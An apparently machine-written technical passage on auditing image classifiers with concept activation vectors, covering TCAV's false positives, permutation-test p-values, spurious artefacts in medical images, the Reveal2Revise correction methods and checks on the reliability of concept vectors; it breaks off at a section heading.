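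Meaningless vectors can score far from 0.5 because the images of one class often have similar gradients. A vector that makes an acute angle with one of these gradients is likely to do so with most of the others, so most of the images move the score in the same direction.

More runs make the problem of false positives worse. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* finds that the variance of an average over s independent runs falls in proportion to 1/s. This helps an auditor who wants a reproducible score, but an irrelevant concept can also have one.

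The same caution applies to *α-TCAV*, a more recent remedy that replaces each image's yes-or-no vote with a graded one. Its calibrated version divides the image's concept sensitivity by τ, the standard deviation the sensitivity would have if the auditor redrew the example images, and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1 with the cumulative normal distribution. With τ = 0.2, a sensitivity of 0.1 gives a vote of 0.69 and a sensitivity of 0.6 gives a vote of 0.999, whereas TCAV would count both as 1. Under the paper's assumptions, the vote is the probability that the underlying sensitivity is positive. This makes the score steadier for borderline concepts. But τ, like the spread in the t-test, measures only how precisely the auditor has estimated the vector, so a precisely estimated vector for an irrelevant concept can still receive votes close to 1.

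### Colour for aprons and texture for sharks

Pfau and colleagues compared the significance tests of TCAV and RCAV on two negative controls, colour for the class "apron" and texture for the class "shark", and counted every significant result as a false positive. TCAV's t-test had a false-positive rate of 100%. RCAV's test had rates of 5% for colour and 13% for texture before correction for multiple tests, and 0% for both after correction.

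They also separated the effects of the new score and the new test:

- With the permutation test, the false-positive rate was 13% for RCAV's score and 60% for TCAV's.
- With the t-test, the rates were 93% and 100%.
- An intermediate test gave 40% and 80%. This is probably the third option in the code, which builds the null distribution from vectors of Gaussian random numbers.

On these figures, an auditor who adopts RCAV's score but keeps the t-test gains almost nothing. Adopting only the permutation test helps more but still leaves a majority of false positives, so both changes seem necessary.

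The 60% needs an explanation, because a permutation test should be significant only about 5% of the time when there is nothing to find. One possible cause is a small inconsistency in the code. For RCAV's score, it correctly counts shuffled scores that are at least as extreme as the real one, but for TCAV's score it counts only those that are more extreme. If the real score and all 500 shuffled scores are 0 or 1, they are all 0.5 away from the centre, so no shuffled score is more extreme than the real one and the p-value is 0. Counting ties would give a p-value of 1. If the researchers used this version of the code, some of TCAV's false positives come from the handling of ties, and the comparison overstates how much the new score contributes.

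The number of tests also seems small. All six percentages are rounded multiples of one fifteenth, as they would be if each came from 15 tests. RCAV's 13% would then be 2 significant results out of 15. If the true rate were 5% and the tests were independent, two or more would occur by chance about 17% of the time, so the 13% doesn't suggest that the permutation test is faulty. Similarly, 0 out of 15 is only weak evidence of a rate near zero, because the true rate could still be as high as about 18%. The gap between TCAV and RCAV is too large to be due to chance, at least on these two controls.

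Both controls also assume that the network doesn't link the paired concept and class, which Pfau and colleagues chose because they look unrelated. Aprons come in many colours, but the ones in a training set might be mostly white, and photographs of sharks tend to show rippled water, which is a texture. If the network relies on either, some of the "false" positives are true, and RCAV missed a real dependence when it reported nothing. Unlike the contrast benchmark, neither control includes a direct measurement of how changing the concept affects the output.

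A test can achieve a low false-positive rate by reporting very little, so it must also reliably detect concepts that matter. Ordering pairs of images by their dependence on contrast shows that the image-level scores carry information, but it doesn't measure how often the corrected test would detect a weak shortcut.

### When the p-value comes out as zero

The correction for multiple tests depends on very small p-values, which are the hardest to estimate by shuffling. With 10 tests and an overall threshold of 0.05, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.005 for each test. With 500 permutations, a concept passes if at most 2 shuffled scores are at least as extreme as the real one, because 2/500 = 0.004. It fails if there are 3 or more, because 3/500 = 0.006. The code therefore has an option to stop shuffling at the third such score, since the concept can no longer pass.

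If no shuffled score is as extreme as the real one, the formula gives a p-value of exactly 0. This cannot be right, since the real labelling is itself one of the possible labellings and so some arrangement always does at least as well. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found this mistake throughout the literature on genomics, where researchers often test thousands of genes at once. They show that using b/m as the p-value, where b is the number of shuffled scores at least as extreme as the real one and m the number of permutations, usually makes the false-positive rate higher than the threshold. For a threshold t, the actual rate is

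(⌊m × t⌋ + 1) / (m + 1)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For 500 permutations and a threshold of 0.005, this is 3/501, or about 0.006.

The standard remedy is to add 1 to both numbers:

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

The smallest possible p-value is then 1/(m + 1). In the example with 10 tests, a concept with 2 extreme shuffled scores now fails, with a p-value of 3/501 ≈ 0.006, while a concept with 1 passes, with 2/501 ≈ 0.004. The correct limit is therefore 1 extreme score instead of 2. This version is slightly cautious when the auditor draws shuffles at random and may repeat some, but the difference is negligible with hundreds of concept images because there are so many possible labellings.

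The error is minor for 10 tests but becomes serious in a larger audit, because the Bonferroni threshold shrinks while the number of permutations often stays the same. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene has an effect, about 30 will have a p-value of 0, and no correction can remove them, because 0 is below every threshold.

The audit in the first section has 100 tests and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0005. With 500 permutations and the uncorrected formula, a concept passes only if its p-value is 0. An irrelevant concept has a 1/501 chance of this, or about 0.002, which is four times the threshold. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in the audit is about 18%, although the Bonferroni correction is supposed to keep it to 5%. With the corrected formula, no concept can pass, because the smallest possible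 p-value is also about 0.002. The auditor would need at least 1,999 permutations per test for any concept to pass.

According to a comment in Keiser Lab's code, a p-value for the ranking of images is accurate only down to 1/(number of permutations + 1), but the code reports the plain share both there and for the dataset-level score. This mistake can only add false positives, so it does not explain the published rate of 0% after correction. However, an auditor who reuses the code on a larger set of concepts should change the formula.

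### What the permutation test rules out

Even with the right formula, the permutation test guarantees a false-positive rate of 5% only for concepts unrelated to the activations, because that is the case that shuffling the labels simulates. In the terms of the first section, these are concepts that the network does not *encode*, whereas an audit is meant to determine whether the network *uses* a concept. Almost any image classifier will encode colour and texture, so the guarantee does not apply to them. The low false-positive rates for aprons and sharks are experimental results from two cases.

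The test also doesn't protect against confounded concept images. Suppose an auditor tests the contrast-biased lymph-node network for "dark nuclei", using example images that also have higher contrast. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with both the nuclei and the contrast, so the shuffled vectors will seldom score as high as the original. The p-value will correctly be small, because the original vector is not noise. But the auditor will be wrong to report that the network relies on dark nuclei, however many permutations the test used.

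## Image artefacts the auditor does not know about

Pfau and colleagues knew that their lymph-node network relied on contrast because they had trained it to. An auditor who receives a finished network doesn't know what it relies on, and a TCAV score covers only the concept the auditor chose to test. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who has to check a network that detects knee arthritis. She doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays. If she tests only medical concepts, will their scores give her any hint that something is wrong?

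### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues used three datasets: hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone development (12,282 for training), knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis (5,778 for training), and photographs of ten dog breeds. They altered the images of one class, such as the hands of children before puberty, by adding the hospital tag "MGH", adding vertical stripes or blurring the background. People easily see the tag and the stripes but can overlook the blur. They then trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50 on the data.

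A network trained on such images doesn't necessarily use the artefact, so the researchers added it to images that the network had not assigned to the altered class and recorded how many switched to that class. The spurious score is the fraction that switched, so it is 0.9 if adding the tag changes the prediction to "pre-puberty" for 90 of 100 hand images. They called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three artefacts. Like the ink study, this test changes the image and measures the output, so it does not depend on any explanation method. The cut-offs exclude networks that rely moderately on an artefact, which are probably common in practice and harder to catch.

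The researchers then made three comparisons:

- **Known artefact.** They compared the spurious network's explanations of images with the artefact to an ideal explanation that marks only the artefact.
- **Unknown artefact.** They compared the spurious and normal networks' explanations of clean images. If these look alike, an auditor who has only clean images gets no warning.
- **False alarm.** They compared the two networks' explanations of images that contain the artefact. If these look alike, the method may blame a network that ignores the artefact.

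### What the concept scores detected

For the hand X-rays, the medical concepts were six regions that radiologists examine to judge bone age: three groups of finger joints, the two forearm bones and the wrist. A radiologist marked these regions. The researchers used 325 images per concept and trained each concept vector 100 times. They compared sets of scores with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

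TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when Adebayo and colleagues tested for them, but it missed the blur even when they supplied blurred images as the concept. It also gave few false positives, unlike in Pfau and colleagues' tests on aprons and sharks. The two findings are compatible because Adebayo and colleagues compared spurious networks with normal ones, whereas the usual t-test is run on a single network. An auditor seldom has a matching network known to be clean to compare against.

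When the researchers tested only the six hand regions, the scores of spurious and normal networks did not differ significantly for any artefact. To see why, suppose a normal network computes its logit as 2w, where w measures wrist development, and a spurious one computes 2w + 5t, where t is 1 if the tag is present and 0 otherwise. The gradient with respect to w is 2 in both networks, so the wrist score is the same however large the effect of the tag.

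A non-significant difference does not show that the scores are equal. If the test compared one average score per region, it had six numbers on each side. It could then reach significance only if the two cumulative distributions differed by at least 5/6 at some point, so it would have missed many real differences. Whatever the test's power, the toy example gives a good reason to expect little from medical concepts.

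### Heat maps, training images and human judges

Adebayo and colleagues tested four kinds of heat map and measured similarity with an index that is 1 for identical images. For the tag in hand X-rays, the spurious network's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to the ideal map. But the normal network's maps also scored 0.46 to 0.61, so they highlighted a tag that the network hardly used. For the blur, similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.21. This last result is less certain, because another table in the appendix, under a different metric name, gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison.

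The test for unknown artefacts is harder to interpret. On clean hand X-rays, three of the four methods gave maps with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 between the tag-reliant and normal networks. This is weak similarity by the researchers' own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ, but the researchers still conclude that the maps would not reveal the problem. They may be right, since maps from two normal networks trained from different random starting points might differ just as much, but they don't report that comparison.

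They also tested training-point ranking, which estimates how strongly each training image influences the prediction for a test image. If the auditor chose a test image with a tag, the most influential training images tended to have tags too, and the same held for the stripes and the blur. An auditor who did not suspect the artefact could be misled by a common quality check, the share of the most influential images that belong to the test image's class. This share rose in spurious networks, which made them look better.

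Finally, the researchers asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model. Participants saw TCAV scores, heat maps of one kind, or influential training images, except for a control group that saw only predictions. Half the conditions included a warning about possible artefacts. The table gives the median ratings.

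| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without the warning, no explanation led people to reject the spurious network conclusively. With the warning, only people who also had the TCAV scores rejected it. The warning also lowered the TCAV group's rating of the normal network by a point, so part of the effect may be general suspicion.

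### Can a trained classifier see more than a person?

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object that these metrics are hard to interpret and can't be compared across types of explanation. To show this, they built an ideal heat map that marked a planted stripe perfectly and a random one made of noise. The ideal map scored 1.000 and the random one 0.965 on the metric for known artefacts. They scored 0.991 and 0.996 on the metric for unknown artefacts, so an auditor could not tell from these numbers that the random map was useless.

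The demonstration may exaggerate the problem. Adebayo and colleagues measured a similarity below 0.001 between two random images, compared with 0.965 in the demonstration. The difference may come from how each team scaled its noise, because the similarity index contains small constants that push it towards 1 when both images hardly vary. But the broader objection holds, because a similarity of 0.37 is hard to interpret without knowing the score for two normal networks.

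For each artefact, Cardozo and colleagues train 100 spurious and 100 normal networks and generate explanations from them. They train a separate classifier on the explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then use it to predict whether an explanation from one of the remaining 60 networks comes from a spurious or a normal one. They propose the classifier's accuracy as the score, which has a built-in baseline of 0.5 for guessing.

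The tests used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, with a square, a stripe or noise as the artefact. Heat maps scored 0.72 to 0.83 on the first collection and 0.99 to 1.00 on the second. Influential training images scored 0.80 to 0.89 and 0.68 to 0.87. The concept method scored 0.71 to 0.74 and 0.57 to 0.72, the lowest in most of the comparisons. This method predicts concepts from a network's activations and is different from TCAV, so its result is only weak evidence about TCAV.

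All three types of explanation scored above 0.5 even on clean images from classes that never had the artefact. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations contain information about unknown artefacts that people often can't see. But their classifier had been trained on 70 networks with exactly that artefact, and an auditor who has one network and doesn't suspect an artefact has no comparable training data. The result shows that an artefact leaves traces in the explanations, which is compatible with the finding that people miss them.

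*Right for the Wrong Reason*, a 2023 comparison on chest X-rays by Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, found better results for some methods. The researchers planted three types of artefact and tested five ways of explaining a trained network, along with one classifier designed to be interpretable. SHAP, which estimates how much each part of an image contributes to the output, and Attri-Net, the interpretable classifier, did best and reliably identified the faulty behaviour. None of the six was a concept method. The researchers had also planted the artefacts, so the results are closer to the test for known artefacts than to the engineer's situation.

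### Extracting concepts automatically

An algorithm can propose concepts when the auditor does not know which artefacts to test for. Automatic Concept Extraction (ACE) cuts images into segments, groups segments that produce similar activations in the network, and treats each group as a concept for TCAV. The auditor then looks through the groups and may notice, for example, that one consists of hospital tags.

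ACE can only find what its segmentation isolates. When Adebayo and colleagues tested this on their own artefacts, segmentation picked out the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. Sauter, Lodde and colleagues (2022) had more success in *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*. They ran ACE on five skin-cancer networks, some trained on deliberately biased data, and the extracted concepts made these biases visible. They also found that the concepts were sometimes less intuitive for tissue images than for everyday photographs, which matters because a person still has to recognise the artefact in a group of segments.

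A more recent approach looks for unusual patterns in the network's reasoning instead of in the pixels. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring medical AI safety*, extend a framework called Reveal2Revise, which finds candidate artefacts, represents each one as a direction in the activation space, corrects the network and tests it again. They applied it to four medical datasets:

| Dataset | Size | Planted artefact | Artefacts already present |
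|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019, skin lesions | 25,331 images | Black circle, as from a microscope, in 20% of melanomas | Rulers, band-aids, skin markings, reflections |
| HyperKvasir, endoscopy | 10,662 images | Timestamp in 10% of images with disease | Insertion tubes |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | 28,878 images | Extra brightness in 10% of images with an enlarged heart | Pacemakers |
| PTB-XL, heart recordings (ECG) | 21,837 recordings | Constant signal in the first second of one channel, in 50% of recordings with a thickened left ventricle | None tested |

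For the images, they used two convolutional networks (VGG16 and ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B-16), which splits an image into patches and relates them to one another. For the heart recordings, they used a one-dimensional ResNet.

### Looking for unusual reasoning

The search starts with relevance scores, which layer-wise relevance propagation computes by passing the network's output back layer by layer and giving each neuron a share according to its contribution. Pahde and colleagues then group images of one class by how similar their relevance scores are. Suppose most melanoma images get their score from the lesion's colour and border, but a few get it from neurons that respond to parallel lines. Those few would form a group separate from the rest, and an auditor who looks at them may find that they all contain rulers.

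The artefacts an auditor finds depend on where in the network relevance is measured. In the skin images, grouping by pixel relevance found the black circle, which always sits in the same place. It didn't find the rulers, which appear at different positions and angles. Grouping by relevance deeper in the network found both.

The researchers also grouped neurons instead of images. Neurons that respond to rulers or band-aids often formed a separate cluster, but the brightness artefact was hard to recognise this way because the example images for the relevant neurons did not look obviously brighter.

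A search for outliers fails when an artefact is very common. In the heart recordings, half of the affected class contained the planted signal, so the network's use of it was typical. For such cases the researchers use prototypes, which summarise the main ways in which a network arrives at a class. One prototype for the heart recordings clearly focused on the planted signal and covered 50% of the test data.

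Pahde and colleagues report that they detected all the artefacts they considered, though not with every method. For the vision transformer trained on endoscopy images, the appendix shows that the prototypes reflected medically relevant features and none centred on the timestamp. Adding a timestamp to all test images cut that network's accuracy from 0.93 to 0.42, so an auditor relying on prototypes alone would have missed a serious flaw.

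The researchers also knew which artefacts they had planted, and most of the others were familiar from earlier work. They could therefore recognise a meaningful cluster more easily than the participants in the dog-breed study, who had not been warned. One prototype for harmless moles relied on red skin, which is a better sign that the search can reveal something unexpected. A dermatologist would need to judge whether the red skin is an artefact or a useful clue.

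### Ranking images with the concept vector

Once an auditor has a few images with a suspected artefact, the framework trains a concept vector *v* on them and ranks all other images by a bias score:

bias score = v · a(x)

With the vector (0.6, 0.8) from the first section, an image with activation (3, 1) scores 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, and one with activation (0, 1) scores 0.8. The auditor inspects the highest-scoring images that have no artefact label, corrects the labels, retrains the vector and repeats until the labels stop changing. The score does not use a gradient, so it indicates only whether an image contains the artefact.

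Pahde and colleagues measured how well the ranking separates images with each artefact from images without it, using the area under the ROC curve and the average precision. Average precision is high when few images without the artefact appear near the top of the list. The table gives the results for the third block of ResNet-50, with the best single neuron for comparison.

| Artefact | Concept vector, ROC area | Concept vector, average precision | Best neuron, average precision |
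|---|---|---|---|
| Band-aid | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Ruler | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Black circle | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Timestamp | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Pacemaker | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Brightness | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Average precision is more useful here than ROC area because artefacts can be rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 images contain a timestamp and the ROC area is 0.98. A typical timestamped image ranks below about 2% of the 980 clean images, or roughly 20, so the auditor may see as many clean images as timestamped ones. In the last convolutional layer of VGG16, the timestamp vector had a ROC area of 0.98 but an average precision of 0.43.

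The choice of layer also matters. For pacemakers, average precision in ResNet-50 was 0.26 in the first block and 0.83 in the third. The vision transformer, tested only at its last layer, reached 0.47. Concept vectors usually outperformed single neurons, but in the fourth block of ResNet-50 one neuron detected pacemakers with an average precision of 0.95, compared with 0.77 for the vector.

The researchers inspected images that scored very high despite being labelled as free of rulers or pacemakers, and found that some did contain one. The true precision for these artefacts is therefore probably somewhat higher than the table shows.

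### Locating the artefact in the image

Some correction methods require a mask showing which pixels belong to the artefact. To make one, the framework first splits the bias score into the contribution of each activation entry. For the activation (3, 1), the first entry contributes 1.8 and the second 0.8. Relevance propagation then distributes these amounts over the image's pixels, and a threshold turns the resulting heat map into a mask.

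Pahde and colleagues compared these masks with the true positions of two planted artefacts using intersection over union, the area that both masks share divided by the area that at least one covers. The best value was 0.68 for the timestamp but only 0.16 for the black circle, because the networks responded to the circle's edge and not to the whole dark area. The computed mask may be better for some purposes, since it marks what the network uses. Brightness affects the entire image, so the researchers made no mask for it.

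### Correcting the network

The framework offers several corrections. *Right for the Right Reasons* continues training with a penalty on the gradient at pixels inside the artefact mask. A second method, RR-ClArC, needs no mask and penalises TCAV's concept sensitivity S instead:

total loss = classification loss + λ × S²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network can reduce the loss by making its output less sensitive to movement along the vector.

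A third method, P-ClArC, needs no further training. It shifts each image's activation along the vector, for example to the average position of clean images. If that average is 0.8, the activation (3, 1), which has a bias score of 2.6, moves back by 1.8 along (0.6, 0.8) and becomes (1.92, −0.44). The shift can remove useful information. In VGG16, it cut accuracy on clean skin images from 0.85 to 0.42. A "reactive" version, which changes only images that meet a condition, such as appearing to contain the artefact, kept accuracy at 0.84.

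To test the corrections, Pahde and colleagues inserted the planted artefact into test images from every class. The table shows accuracy on these images before and after RR-ClArC.

| Network | Skin, black circle | Endoscopy, timestamp | Chest X-ray, brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.25 → 0.64 | 0.67 → 0.95 | 0.53 → 0.82 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.28 → 0.76 | 0.62 → 0.96 | 0.44 → 0.79 |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.27 → 0.31 | 0.42 → 0.42 | 0.25 → 0.31 |

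Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.03. The method worked well for both convolutional networks but hardly at all for the transformer. Training with true pixel masks helped the transformer more, raising its accuracy to 0.59 on skin images and 0.54 on endoscopy images. Both figures were still far below its accuracy on clean images, which was 0.81 for skin and 0.93 for endoscopy.

Overall accuracy on the heart recordings hardly showed the problem, since it was 0.96 on clean recordings and 0.94 on those with the planted signal. But when the signal was present, the network wrongly reported a thickened left ventricle in 43% of recordings from patients without one. RR-ClArC reduced this false positive rate to 9% and P-ClArC to 2%.

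### How much work remains for people

The framework automates the search for candidates, the ranking and the masks, but experts must still decide whether an unusual cluster is an artefact or a rare but valid sign of disease, check the highest-ranked images, and choose what the network should unlearn. Choosing the layer also requires some labelled images, because the best layer differs between artefacts and even between ranking and locating the same artefact.

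Using computed masks in place of the true ones is the clearest way to save work. In VGG16, training with computed masks raised accuracy on skin images with the black circle to 0.73, the same as with the true masks, even though the two sets of masks overlapped poorly. On endoscopy images, accuracy was 0.95 with computed masks and 0.96 with true masks. In ResNet-50, computed masks did worse than true masks on skin images, with accuracies of 0.43 and 0.51.

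The reduction in image labelling is harder to judge. Pahde and colleagues evaluated the ranking with existing labels for rulers, band-aids and pacemakers, some of which came from other researchers. They don't report how many images an expert must inspect when starting from a small cluster, or how much worse the first vector is than the final one. The average precision suggests that the ranking reduces labelling a lot for band-aids and brightness and less for pacemakers, but only after someone has noticed the artefact.

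### Whether a successful correction confirms the audit

Before the correction, adding the black circle to all skin images raised the share of non-melanoma lesions that ResNet-50 classified as melanoma from 2% to 85%. This is the best evidence that these networks relied on the artefacts. The circle could also lower accuracy by hiding part of the lesion, but that would not obviously push so many lesions into melanoma, the only class that had circles in training.

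P-ClArC changes only the activation along the concept vector *v*, and its reactive form raised ResNet-50's accuracy on images with the circle from 0.28 to 0.60, so *v* must capture at least part of what the network used. The methods that retrain were compared with an uncorrected network that had the same kind of extra training without the penalty, so extra training alone does not explain the improvement. A further control would apply the same correction to a random vector or to a concept that the network does not use. If accuracy rose there too, the improvement would be weak evidence about the chosen concept.

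A drop in concept sensitivity is much weaker evidence of repair than a rise in accuracy on images with the artefact. In the vision transformer, RR-ClArC reduced the average sensitivity to the artefact to 0.00 on all three image datasets, yet accuracy on images with the artefact barely changed. An auditor who checked only the sensitivity would have wrongly concluded that the network was repaired.

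Suppose a timestamp moves activations by (1, 1), but the concept vector is (1, 0). A network that computes its logit as (2, 1) · a has a concept sensitivity of 2, and the timestamp raises its logit by 3. Penalising this sensitivity might change the logit to (0, 3) · a. The sensitivity is then 0, but the timestamp still raises the logit by 3.

A network's behaviour can also improve when its audit score barely falls or even rises. Pahde and colleagues measure reliance by the distance of the TCAV score from 0.5. In VGG16, training with true masks raised accuracy on timestamped images from 0.67 to 0.96, but this distance fell only from 0.34 to 0.30. For the heart recordings, it rose from 0.06 to 0.10 with P-ClArC, even though the false alarms almost disappeared. Because the score and the behaviour can change independently, only the behaviour shows whether the correction worked.

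All of these accuracy figures concern planted artefacts, which the researchers could add to any image. For real rulers and pacemakers, they report detection and ranking but not accuracy before and after correction. An auditor could extend the test by using the masks to cut a ruler out of one photograph, pasting it into others and counting how many predictions change. This would apply the spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues to an artefact found during the audit. The pasted rulers would have to look natural, since the network might otherwise respond to the edges of the cut-out. The auditor could measure that effect by pasting in the same number of patches of plain skin.

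## A melanoma classifier and the reliability of the concept vector

An auditor who uses a TCAV score, or a correction based on a concept vector, assumes that the vector represents the concept it is named after. The auditor names the vector based on the example images, and TCAV does not test whether the name is accurate. Nicolson and colleagues studied this problem in a melanoma classifier and decided not to interpret scores that looked medically sensible.

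They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma in the ISIC 2019 skin images, and it reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.91. They then tested 12 clinical signs, such as regular and irregular streaks, that experts had labelled in a second collection. They also tested three artefacts: rulers, dark corners from a circular aperture, and dark borders (blacked-out rectangles). Each concept had 70 example images.

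The scores initially looked reassuring. Irregular and atypical signs scored high for melanoma, many scores agreed across layers, and the artefacts were often not significant. An auditor could easily have reported that the network judges lesions much as a dermatologist does.

The first reason to doubt the vectors was the accuracy of the linear classifiers behind them. Classifiers trained to separate images of a clinical sign from random skin images labelled only 50% to 65% of held-out images correctly, compared with 80% to 90% for the artefacts. Guessing gives 50% when the two sets are equally large, so some of the clinical vectors were close to arbitrary.

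The random images may be part of the problem, because a random photograph of a lesion can also show the sign. If 40% of them do, even a perfect detector will be marked wrong on those images, and its measured accuracy can't exceed 80%. The researchers therefore replaced the random images with images in which the experts had labelled the sign "absent". Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%, still well below the accuracy for the artefacts. The researchers suspect the artefacts are easier to recognise.

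The TCAV scores looked much the same with either set of vectors. This should worry an auditor, because it means a vector that barely detects its concept can still produce a plausible score.

### What the comparison images add to the vector

Comparing the vectors with one another gave the second reason for doubt. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. "Regular blood vessels" and "irregular blood vessels" have opposed meanings, so their vectors should be less similar to each other than to those of other concepts. With the "absent" images, however, the "regular" vector had a similarity of 0.11 with the "irregular" one and a zero or negative similarity with every other concept. This pattern disappeared with random images.

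Nicolson and colleagues think the cause is that both concepts share the same comparison images. For example, suppose the first entry of an activation measures how visible the vessels are and the second measures how regular they are. Suppose also that the average activation is (3, 1) for regular vessels, (3, −1) for irregular ones and (0, 0) for images without visible vessels. Subtracting the last average from the other two gives the concept vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Both mostly represent the presence of vessels, so if the melanoma logit rises whenever vessels are visible, both concepts score high and regularity hardly matters.

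Comparing regular vessels directly with irregular ones would give (0, 2), which is the difference a dermatologist cares about. The relative CAVs of Kim and colleagues use this kind of direct comparison. The comparison images are therefore part of the concept's definition, and an auditor should report them with the score.

A similarity of 0.11 is small, and two vectors that both concern blood vessels could reasonably have something in common, so on its own it would be weak evidence of a fault. But the clinical vectors also had low accuracy, and the researchers concluded that neither set could give meaningful TCAV scores. That seems right, since the only support for the scores was that they matched what dermatologists expect.

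### Disagreement between layers

The melanoma case illustrates three properties of concept vectors that Nicolson and colleagues define and test. For the tests they generated Elements, the synthetic dataset of coloured shapes mentioned in the first section. Each picture contains four objects that vary in colour, shape and texture. Because the classes are combinations such as "striped triangles", the researchers know which concepts a network with near-perfect accuracy should use.

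The first property is inconsistency between layers. Let f be the part of the network that turns an activation a₁ at one layer into the activation a₂ at a later layer. Two vectors v₁ and v₂ for the same concept are consistent if, for every image,

f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂

In other words, a step along v₁ at the earlier layer has exactly the same effect as a step along v₂ at the later one. A single ReLU is enough to prevent this. Suppose v₁ adds 2 to an entry. If the entry was 1, it becomes 3 and the ReLU's output rises by 2. If it was −1, it becomes 1 and the output rises by only 1. If it was −5, it becomes −3 and the output stays at 0. No single step at the later layer can match all three changes.

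The researchers prove that exact consistency requires f to be linear, except for a component that repeats with a period of exactly v₁. A real network is very unlikely to meet this condition. They also measure the distance between the two sides of the equation. For "striped" in an ImageNet network, this distance is smaller than for random vectors, but it stays above zero even when they adjust v₂ to minimize it. They suspect that vectors at different layers represent different aspects of a concept.

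Some inconsistency is therefore normal, but it matters to an auditor if it reverses the score. In Elements, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next. The linear classifiers for shapes were over 93% accurate at every layer tested, so low accuracy does not explain the reversal.

To measure how common such reversals are, the researchers take the share of layers at which the TCAV score exceeds the average score of random vectors:

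layer consistency = 2 × |share of layers above the random average − 0.5|

The result is 1 if all eight layers are on the same side of the average, and 0.5 if six of the eight are above it. The mean was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for the ImageNet network, but 23% and 14% of the combinations of concept and class, respectively, scored 0.5 or less.

The recommended check is to compute concept vectors at several layers. In the melanoma network, this prevented a mistaken conclusion about rulers, which seemed to raise the melanoma logit at one layer and lower it at another. The accuracies at the two layers differed by less than one percentage point, so there was no good reason to prefer either result. Agreement between layers is much weaker evidence than disagreement. Many of the clinical signs had consistent scores across layers, but the researchers still refused to interpret them.

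### Entangled concepts

A concept vector is entangled with a second concept if images that show the second concept have a higher dot product with the vector than images that don't. For example, a "red" vector is entangled with "triangle" if triangles of any colour have a higher dot product with it than other shapes do. We then can't tell how much of the TCAV score for red is due to colour and how much to shape.

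To test for entanglement, Nicolson and colleagues trained several vectors per concept and averaged the cosine similarities for every pair of concepts. They did this for three versions of Elements:

- When every combination of colour and shape was equally likely, the "red" and "triangle" vectors showed no positive similarity.
- When only triangles could be red, the similarity was slightly positive. This was enough to give "red" the high score for "striped triangles" discussed in the first section.
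- When all triangles were red and nothing else was, the two vectors were almost as similar to each other as repeated vectors for the same concept.

The colour vectors were also entangled with one another, but negatively. A shape in Elements has only one colour, so a red shape cannot be blue or green, and the "red" vector had a negative similarity with the "blue" and "green" vectors. A high score for red may therefore mean that the network responds to the absence of blue.

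The recommended check is to list which concepts should be similar or opposed and compare the list with the measured similarities, as the researchers did with the blood vessels. This can expose a vector that fails to represent its concept, but only if the auditor includes the entangled concept. In the earlier "ruler" vector example, the check could have revealed the dim lighting only if the auditor also had a vector for lighting.

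### Position in the image

Before training a concept vector, the auditor usually flattens a convolutional layer's grid of activations, so the vector has separate entries for each position. If most of the striped example images have their stripes on the left, the vector may represent stripes on the left rather than stripes in general. Nicolson and colleagues call a vector spatially dependent if activations from images with the concept in one place have a higher dot product with it than activations from images with the concept elsewhere.

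They tested this on a version of Elements with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". They trained one "striped" vector on images with stripes only on the left and another on images with stripes only on the right. The left-side vector scored high for the class, but the right-side vector's score often did not differ significantly from those of random vectors. The network's response to stripes therefore depended on their position, as it should for this class. An auditor can use such pairs to check whether a network wrongly treats the same sign differently in different parts of an image.

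The recommended check is to reshape the vector into the original grid and compute the length of the vector's part in each cell, which the researchers call the spatial norm. A cell with the entries (3, 4) has a norm of 5, and one with (0.3, 0.4) has a norm of 0.5. If the gradients in the two cells are equally long, the first cell can contribute up to ten times as much to the concept sensitivity. A map of these norms shows which parts of the image can affect the score. The auditor should average the maps of several vectors, because the maps of single "striped" vectors were uneven, and the unevenness averaged out over repeated runs.

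In the melanoma network, the maps for the clinical signs were brightest in the centre, where the lesion is, and the early-layer map for dark corners was brightest in the corners. But for dark borders, the norms were high only at the top. The researchers flipped the example images at random to remove any bias in position. Accuracy improved and the artefact scores became significant at more layers, but the map for dark borders changed little. After all the checks, the network seemed sensitive to dark corners, though the evidence was weak because the scores varied a lot between vectors.

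### Why the best separating direction can be the wrong one

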